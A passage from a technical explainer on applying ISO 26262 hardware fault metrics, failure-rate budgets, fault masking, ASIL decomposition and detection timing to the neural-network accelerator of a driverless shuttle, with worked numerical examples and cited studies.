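A multiple-point fault is latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it. This definition also relies on a driver. Texas Instruments (2020) notes that alerting drivers helps control the effects of random hardware faults. In an empty robotaxi, nobody sees a warning lamp, so the vehicle itself has to respond to the warning.

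The third metric, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), estimates how often such failures will violate the safety goal. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) describes the second edition's version as an average probability of failure. Engineers take the average over the vehicle's operating life because hidden faults become more likely as the hardware ages.

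*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) works through an example from electric power steering. The circuit that drives the motor has a failure rate of 28 FIT, and a check on the current covers 90% of its faults. The other 10% are residual faults, at 2.8 FIT. The covered faults, at 25.2 FIT, do harm only if the check has also failed, for instance because the relay that cuts the power is stuck. A test at every start-up checks for a stuck relay, and the article assumes one start-up per hour on average. A robotaxi that runs for 22 hours at a stretch could operate with a stuck relay for 22 times as long before the next test.

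Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a support article from the German chipmaker, lists the targets in the 2018 edition:

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Rate of safety goal violations | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT) |

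According to In Compliance Magazine, the rate target is recommended at ASIL B and required at C and D, and ASIL A has none. A company can take its targets from the figures in Part 5 or justify different ones. It can also replace the PMHF calculation with a second method that evaluates each cause of a violation separately.

If 100,000 vehicles barely met the ASIL D rate and each drove for 8,000 hours, the fleet would have about eight violations of the safety goal in total, not all of which would injure someone.

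### A budget for the accelerator's memory

In a hypothetical example, the memory in the shuttle's accelerator (the chip that runs the network) has a fault rate of 1,000 FIT without protection. If 1% of the faults produce a dangerous output, the dangerous rate is 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That uses the whole ASIL D allowance and leaves nothing for the processors, sensors, brakes and steering. A check that catches 99% of the dangerous faults reduces the rate to 0.1 FIT.

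If the other 99% of faults count as safe, the unprotected memory has a single-point fault metric of 1 − 10/1,000 = 99%, which meets the ASIL D target without any safety mechanism. Only the limit per hour shows that the memory needs protection.

Engineers have to divide the 10 FIT among all the hardware that serves the safety goal. In an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the control unit takes 3 FIT and the other components share the rest. ISO (2018) gives another example in an annex to Part 5, for an item made of two systems.

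In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) divided the allowance in proportion to chip area. They studied a commercial accelerator design in four sizes and assumed that it would take up 12% to 27% of a driving chip, which gives it 1.2 to 2.7 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, but its later figures match the higher numbers.) If each calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, 1.2 FIT allows about one wrong answer in 10¹⁶ calculations.

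They injected more than two million faults at circuit level for each of three networks, two for images and one for speech. All four accelerator sizes met the targets for ASIL B and C but missed the stricter target for ASIL D. The result is somewhat favorable to the accelerator because it leaves out crashes and assumes that other mechanisms protect the memories. The accelerator's assumed share of the chip also looks large for a design meant for small embedded devices, and a smaller share would make the target stricter.

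Duplicating the whole accelerator would double its area. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that they could reach ASIL D with 38% more area by duplicating two sensitive blocks and using sturdier storage cells in two others. The duplicated blocks direct the flow of data and decode the weights.

### Do masked faults count as safe?

The budget depends heavily on the claim that only 1% of faults are dangerous. That figure is plausible, since most of the studies that Li and colleagues compiled found between 0.1% and 1.6%. The dispute is about whether a company may treat the other 99% as safe.

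ISO's wording favours the company because a safe fault only has to avoid *significantly* raising the probability of a violation. It doesn't have to be harmless in every case. Chipmakers also classify faults as safe on much weaker evidence than thousands of fault injections. Texas Instruments (2020) explains that customers often can't establish the ratio of safe to dangerous failures, because the hardware is too complex and they can't see enough of its design. It therefore assumes that 50% of transient faults in memory and digital logic are safe and that no other faults are, though customers may change these assumptions.

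*New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System* (2020) uses a stricter definition, under which a fault is safe only if it is known to be unable to cause any failure, for example because the program never uses that part of the processor. Such faults often make up 20% or 30% of the total. A flipped bit in the shuttle's network doesn't qualify just because the network usually tolerates it, because the same flip might be harmless on a sunny street but make the network miss a pedestrian at dusk.

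Masking also changes with the software. Tyagi and colleagues found that the block that moves data from memory can be less resilient than the activation block when the accelerator runs one image network, but not necessarily with another. They warn that protection designed around a few networks may be inadequate for others. Retraining is a smaller change than switching networks, but the measured 1% still applies only to the version that engineers tested.

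A more basic problem is that the 1% is ambiguous. If 1% of faults are dangerous on every image, the budget is correct. But if every fault is dangerous on 1% of images, a corrupted weight that stays in memory will soon produce a dangerous output. At 20 images a second, and treating the images as independent, the chance of at least one dangerous output within five seconds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, although a single dangerous output rarely causes a crash. Testing each fault on only one image can't distinguish these two cases, so for stored weights, engineers need to test each fault over whole drives.

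Texas Instruments' *Special Considerations for Transient Faults* (2020) explains that, under ISO 26262, engineers should not reduce the base failure rate to account for faults that never reach the output or that error correction repairs. The base failure rate is the input to the safety analysis, so the 1,000 FIT stays unchanged. The company can claim masking in the next step, when it sorts faults into safe and dangerous, but it must state that claim openly. This rule also prevents it from counting the same masking twice.

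Part 11, the guidelines for semiconductors, covers base failure rates, fault injection and the quantitative analysis of digital components (ISO, 2018). But the part is purely informative. ISO describes its content as possible interpretations of the rest of the standard and accepts that there may be others, so the company and its assessor have to settle the matter.

The decision matters more for some protections than for others. The next table applies two protections to the 1,000 FIT. Error correction catches 99% of all memory faults, whether or not they would have affected the output. The range check flags only faults that push values outside their normal range. In this example, those are 99% of the faults that produce a dangerous output and none of the others.

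| Share of faults treated as dangerous | No protection | With error correction | With the range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured masking) | 10 FIT | 0.1 FIT | 0.1 FIT |
| 50% (the chipmaker's default) | 500 FIT | 5 FIT | 490 FIT |
| 100% (no credit for masking) | 1,000 FIT | 10 FIT | 990 FIT |

The two protections look identical if the assessor accepts the measured masking. Otherwise, the range check has almost no value on paper, because it catches none of the faults the network was expected to tolerate. Error correction still meets the target at 50% and narrowly misses it at 100%.

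A company should therefore choose protection that meets the target while assuming little or no masking, and treat measured masking as extra margin. Where that costs too much, it can follow the approach in *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, which starts with conservative estimates for each part of the chip and refines them by detailed fault analysis only where necessary. The refined figure should be the upper end of the confidence interval. If 10 of 1,000 injected faults are dangerous, the estimate is 1% but the 95% upper bound is 1.7%. The company should also state which version of the network and which driving conditions the claim covers.

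### What ASIL decomposition does not relax

A company that can't develop its network to ASIL D may try to divide the requirement. ISO (2018) allows this division, called ASIL decomposition, only between elements with "sufficient independence". For example, the shuttle's camera network and its lidar monitor might each have to make the shuttle brake for a person in its path. If they are independent enough, both can be ASIL B. The standard also allows a split into ASIL D and QM. The company could then develop the network under ordinary quality management, but the monitor would have to meet the safety goal alone.

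Decomposition relaxes the development methods that guard against systematic faults. ISO states in a note to its definition that decomposition does not apply to the requirements on random hardware failures. The two ASIL B elements together must therefore still keep violations of the safety goal below 10 FIT, so they are not allowed 100 FIT each. Audits and similar confirmation measures also stay at the level of the original goal.

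Two independent elements can meet the combined target quite easily. Suppose each has a dangerous failure rate of 100 FIT, nobody repairs a failed element, and harm requires both to fail. Over 8,000 hours, each has a 0.08% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 0.000064%, or an average of 0.08 FIT over that period.

Shared causes can remove most of that advantage. If 5% of each element's failures come from a shared power supply, the supply alone contributes 5 FIT, more than 60 times as much as the two independent failures. At 10%, it uses the entire allowance. ISO calls failures with a shared cause common cause failures and distinguishes them from cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. *In Compliance Magazine* warns that analysts tend to believe events are independent because they drew them as separate boxes in a diagram.

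Independence must also cover systematic faults, because the lower ASIL requires less protection against them. Two networks trained on similar images are therefore poor candidates for decomposition, even if they run on separate chips. A camera network and a lidar monitor with hand-written software have less in common.

### Detection has to come in time

A safety mechanism counts toward coverage of residual faults only if it acts within the fault-tolerant time interval. Within that interval, the system must detect the fault, react to it and reach a safe state, or at least a fallback that can keep driving safely.

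Suppose the shuttle's network processes a stored test image once a second, and this test reveals 99% of dangerous faults. The shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian 15 metres away. It needs about 8.7 metres to stop, so braking must begin within 0.76 seconds. If the monitor takes 0.25 seconds to confirm an alarm and apply the brakes, the test has to reveal the fault within 0.51 seconds. A fault can occur at any point between two tests, so the test reveals only about half of the detectable faults in time. The effective coverage is 99% × 51%, or about 50%, so the dangerous rate falls from 10 FIT to 5 instead of 0.1.

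Running the test three times a second would restore the full 99%, but it would use 15% of the computing time at 20 images a second. A checksum on every multiplication can flag an error sooner, before the network finishes the image. A test at start-up is far too slow to count here, though it can find latent faults in the safety mechanisms.

Detecting a fault is also of little use unless the system can then respond safely. A company that relies on a fallback, as Geissler and colleagues did, has to show that the fallback works and include its hardware in the budget.

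### The argument from safety goal to residual rate

These pieces fit together as a chain of claims, each with its own evidence. For the shuttle, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | No malfunction stops the shuttle from braking for a person in its path (ASIL D) | Hazard analysis | Analysts may overlook situations |
| Fault model | Bit flips and stuck circuits represent the real faults | Beam tests, chipmaker's data | Several values may go wrong at once |
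| Fault rate | The memory has 1,000 FIT | Chipmaker's estimate | Depends on altitude, temperature and use |
| Dangerous share | 1% of faults cause a dangerous output | Fault injection | Depends on the images and the version of the network |
| Protection | The check stops 99% of these in time | Fault injection with the check switched on, timing tests | Faults in the check; slow detection |
| Residual rate | 0.1 FIT remains, within the shuttle's 10 FIT | Calculation | Shared causes; hardware left out of the budget |

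The least reliable figure is usually the share of faults that are dangerous, because it is the only one that can change with every software update. The fault rate is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on neutron flux, which increases with altitude. Texas Instruments' *Assumptions of Use for Calculation of Safety Metrics* (2021) uses the flux at sea level in New York City, but the flux in a high city such as Denver is several times as strong.

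Errors in the chain multiply. Suppose transient faults are three times as frequent where the shuttle operates, 1.6% of them are dangerous, and the check catches 92.5% of the dangerous ones (the average that Li and colleagues measured for a range check on three image classifiers). The residual rate is then 3,000 × 0.016 × 0.075 = 3.6 FIT. Each assumption is realistic, but together they make the result 36 times as high as the original 0.1 FIT. The memory would still be below the 10 FIT allowed for the whole shuttle, but it would use more than a third of that allowance.

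A company should therefore present a range and show which assumptions matter most. In Compliance Magazine makes a similar point about fault trees, the diagrams engineers often use for this calculation. It calls a fault tree analysis "neither a formal proof nor a validation of safety" and describes it as a record of the analyst's best understanding.

### A healthy network can still miss people

Even a perfect hardware argument says nothing about how well the network sees, because ISO leaves nominal performance out of Part 5.

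A fault-free network can miss people far more often than memory faults cause failures. Suppose someone steps out in front of the shuttle once per 1,000 hours and the fault-free network misses one such person in 1,000. That is one miss per million hours, or 1,000 per billion, which is 10,000 times the 0.1 FIT left over from memory faults. Spending more on error correction would hardly make this shuttle safer.

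Fault injection can't reveal errors the network makes without faults, because engineers compare each faulty run with a fault-free one. If the network misses a pedestrian in both runs, the outputs match and the fault counts as masked, so a network that never detected anyone would appear extremely fault tolerant.

The company therefore needs a separate argument under ISO 21448, with tests on people who are hard for the network to detect. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both subjects, so the company can use it to combine the two arguments. The safety case should still state the two rates separately, so that a very low rate doesn't distract readers from a much higher one.

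### What a certificate for a driving computer covers

A chipmaker's ASIL certificate doesn't replace a vehicle company's own safety argument. According to Andreasyan and colleagues, Andes Technology announced in 2025 that its D45-SE processor had achieved full ASIL D certification from the inspection company SGS-TÜV Saar. The design includes two cores in lockstep, error-correcting memory, and protection for the connections between components. The certificate covers the processor core, which is one building block of a driving computer, but not a neural network that a carmaker might run on it.

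Suppliers usually develop such parts without knowing which vehicle will use them, so they have to assume what the safety requirements will be. ISO's term "ASIL capability" therefore means the ability to meet assumed requirements with a given ASIL. For example, a supplier might assume that an external watchdog will restart the processor within 10 milliseconds. A shuttle without such a watchdog doesn't meet the certificate's conditions, even though the certificate is still valid.

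Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* explains that a third-party certificate can help the company that builds the system, but the company must still analyse the part in its own design. For the shuttle, that means checking every assumption of use, adding the part's failure rate to the failure-rate budget and measuring how its faults affect the network. The same analysis has to cover whatever the certificate leaves out, which may include the accelerator that does most of the network's arithmetic.

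Certificates can also apply to organisations. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes an inspection lab that the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, among other standards. Accreditation means that the board has judged the lab competent to carry out inspections. It does not give any computer an ASIL rating, and a vehicle maker would still need the inspection results for its own system.

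A driving computer may also have different ratings for different jobs. Andreasyan and colleagues describe platforms that combine ASIL D braking and steering, ASIL B perception, and QM entertainment software. An advertised "ASIL D platform" could therefore have that rating only for a small, well-protected section that monitors everything else. That may be a sound design, but the buyer needs to know which section runs the pedestrian detector.

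Andreasyan and colleagues expect each over-the-air software update to require new validation, regression checks and fresh evidence. The certificate for an unchanged processor core can remain valid after the network is retrained, but the measured share of dangerous faults may no longer be accurate.
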